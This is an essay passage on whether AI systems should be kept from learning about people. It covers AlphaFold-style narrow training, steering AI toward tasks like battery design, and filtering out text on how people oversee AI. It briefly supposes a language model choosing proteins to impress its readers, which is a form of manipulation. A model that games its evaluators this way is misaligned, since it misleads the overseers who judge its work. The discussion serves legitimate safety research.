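In 2021, Shah cited AlphaFold as evidence that AI can do superhuman scientific work without learning from human guidance. But he would have bet against training a system this way to reason well about science in general, because learning reasoning from people seemed so much easier. Garrabrant hoped researchers could turn more scientific problems into ones like Go, where a program can try solutions and check them. He could imagine this for some questions in mathematics and physics, but did not know how to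 get from there to something like reliable brain scanning.

Developers still rely on human text, even for mathematics. This mostly supports Shah's prediction about general reasoning, but it does not show that capable systems can't be trained without human text. *Thoughts on Human Models* pointed out in 2019 that practical research on safe AI almost always assumed human models, while the work that avoided them was mostly theoretical. The approach may therefore lack results partly because few people have tried it.

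Narrow systems also lose their advantage if developers carelessly connect them to general ones. If a language model chooses which proteins to study and writes up the results, it could choose proteins that impress its readers, even though the protein predictor has no model of humans.

### Choosing tasks that need little knowledge of people

Shah favoured steering AI towards fields such as physics and engineering, but thought that doing so had little to do with technical research. For example, a government could fund better batteries instead of better advertising without needing a new way to train models.

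Giving a system only tasks that don't involve people is the easiest version of the proposal to adopt, but a language model assigned to design a battery still retains information about people from its training text. The choice of task affects what further training rewards, which data the system receives and whom it can contact. If a simulation scores the battery and the system never sees its reviewers, it gains little from using this information and has few chances to do so. The benefit is real but much smaller than the one Garrabrant had in mind, because overseers could no longer treat any reasoning about people as a sign of trouble.

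Shah described competitive pressure against leaving out human models altogether, and steering faces the same pressure. Steering therefore works best where the buyer wants something a test can measure, such as a stronger material or a shorter stopping distance.

### Current positions

The full proposal seems to have attracted little direct argument in 2025 and 2026. Recent supporters of withholding knowledge mostly want to remove a narrower range of material. O'Brien and colleagues recommend filtering out dangerous science as one of several safeguards, and others propose removing text about how people oversee AI. Their reasons resemble Kumar and Garrabrant's argument from bugs, but they expect the model to still learn about people in general.

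Other researchers want AI systems to understand people better. Rocca and colleagues argue that a model should be able to distinguish what it knows from what others know, and they propose this as a goal for alignment research. They point out that language models are already used as tutors, coaches and personal assistants. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* similarly treats losing the ability to understand other minds as a possible harm from safety training. On this view, the proposal is harmful as well as outdated, because it would remove an ability that users need.

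Tice and colleagues found that good examples helped more than filtering, which is a different reason to doubt that keeping a model ignorant is the best protection. If the same were true of manipulation, developers would do better to show a model how to deal honestly with people than to withhold information about people from it. Nobody has tested this for knowledge of psychology.

These objections are strongest for systems that talk to people, such as tutors. Developers of a program that designs train brakes might still start from a general language model because that is cheaper than training a narrow one. They would then have to rely on limiting what the model sees and whom it can reach.
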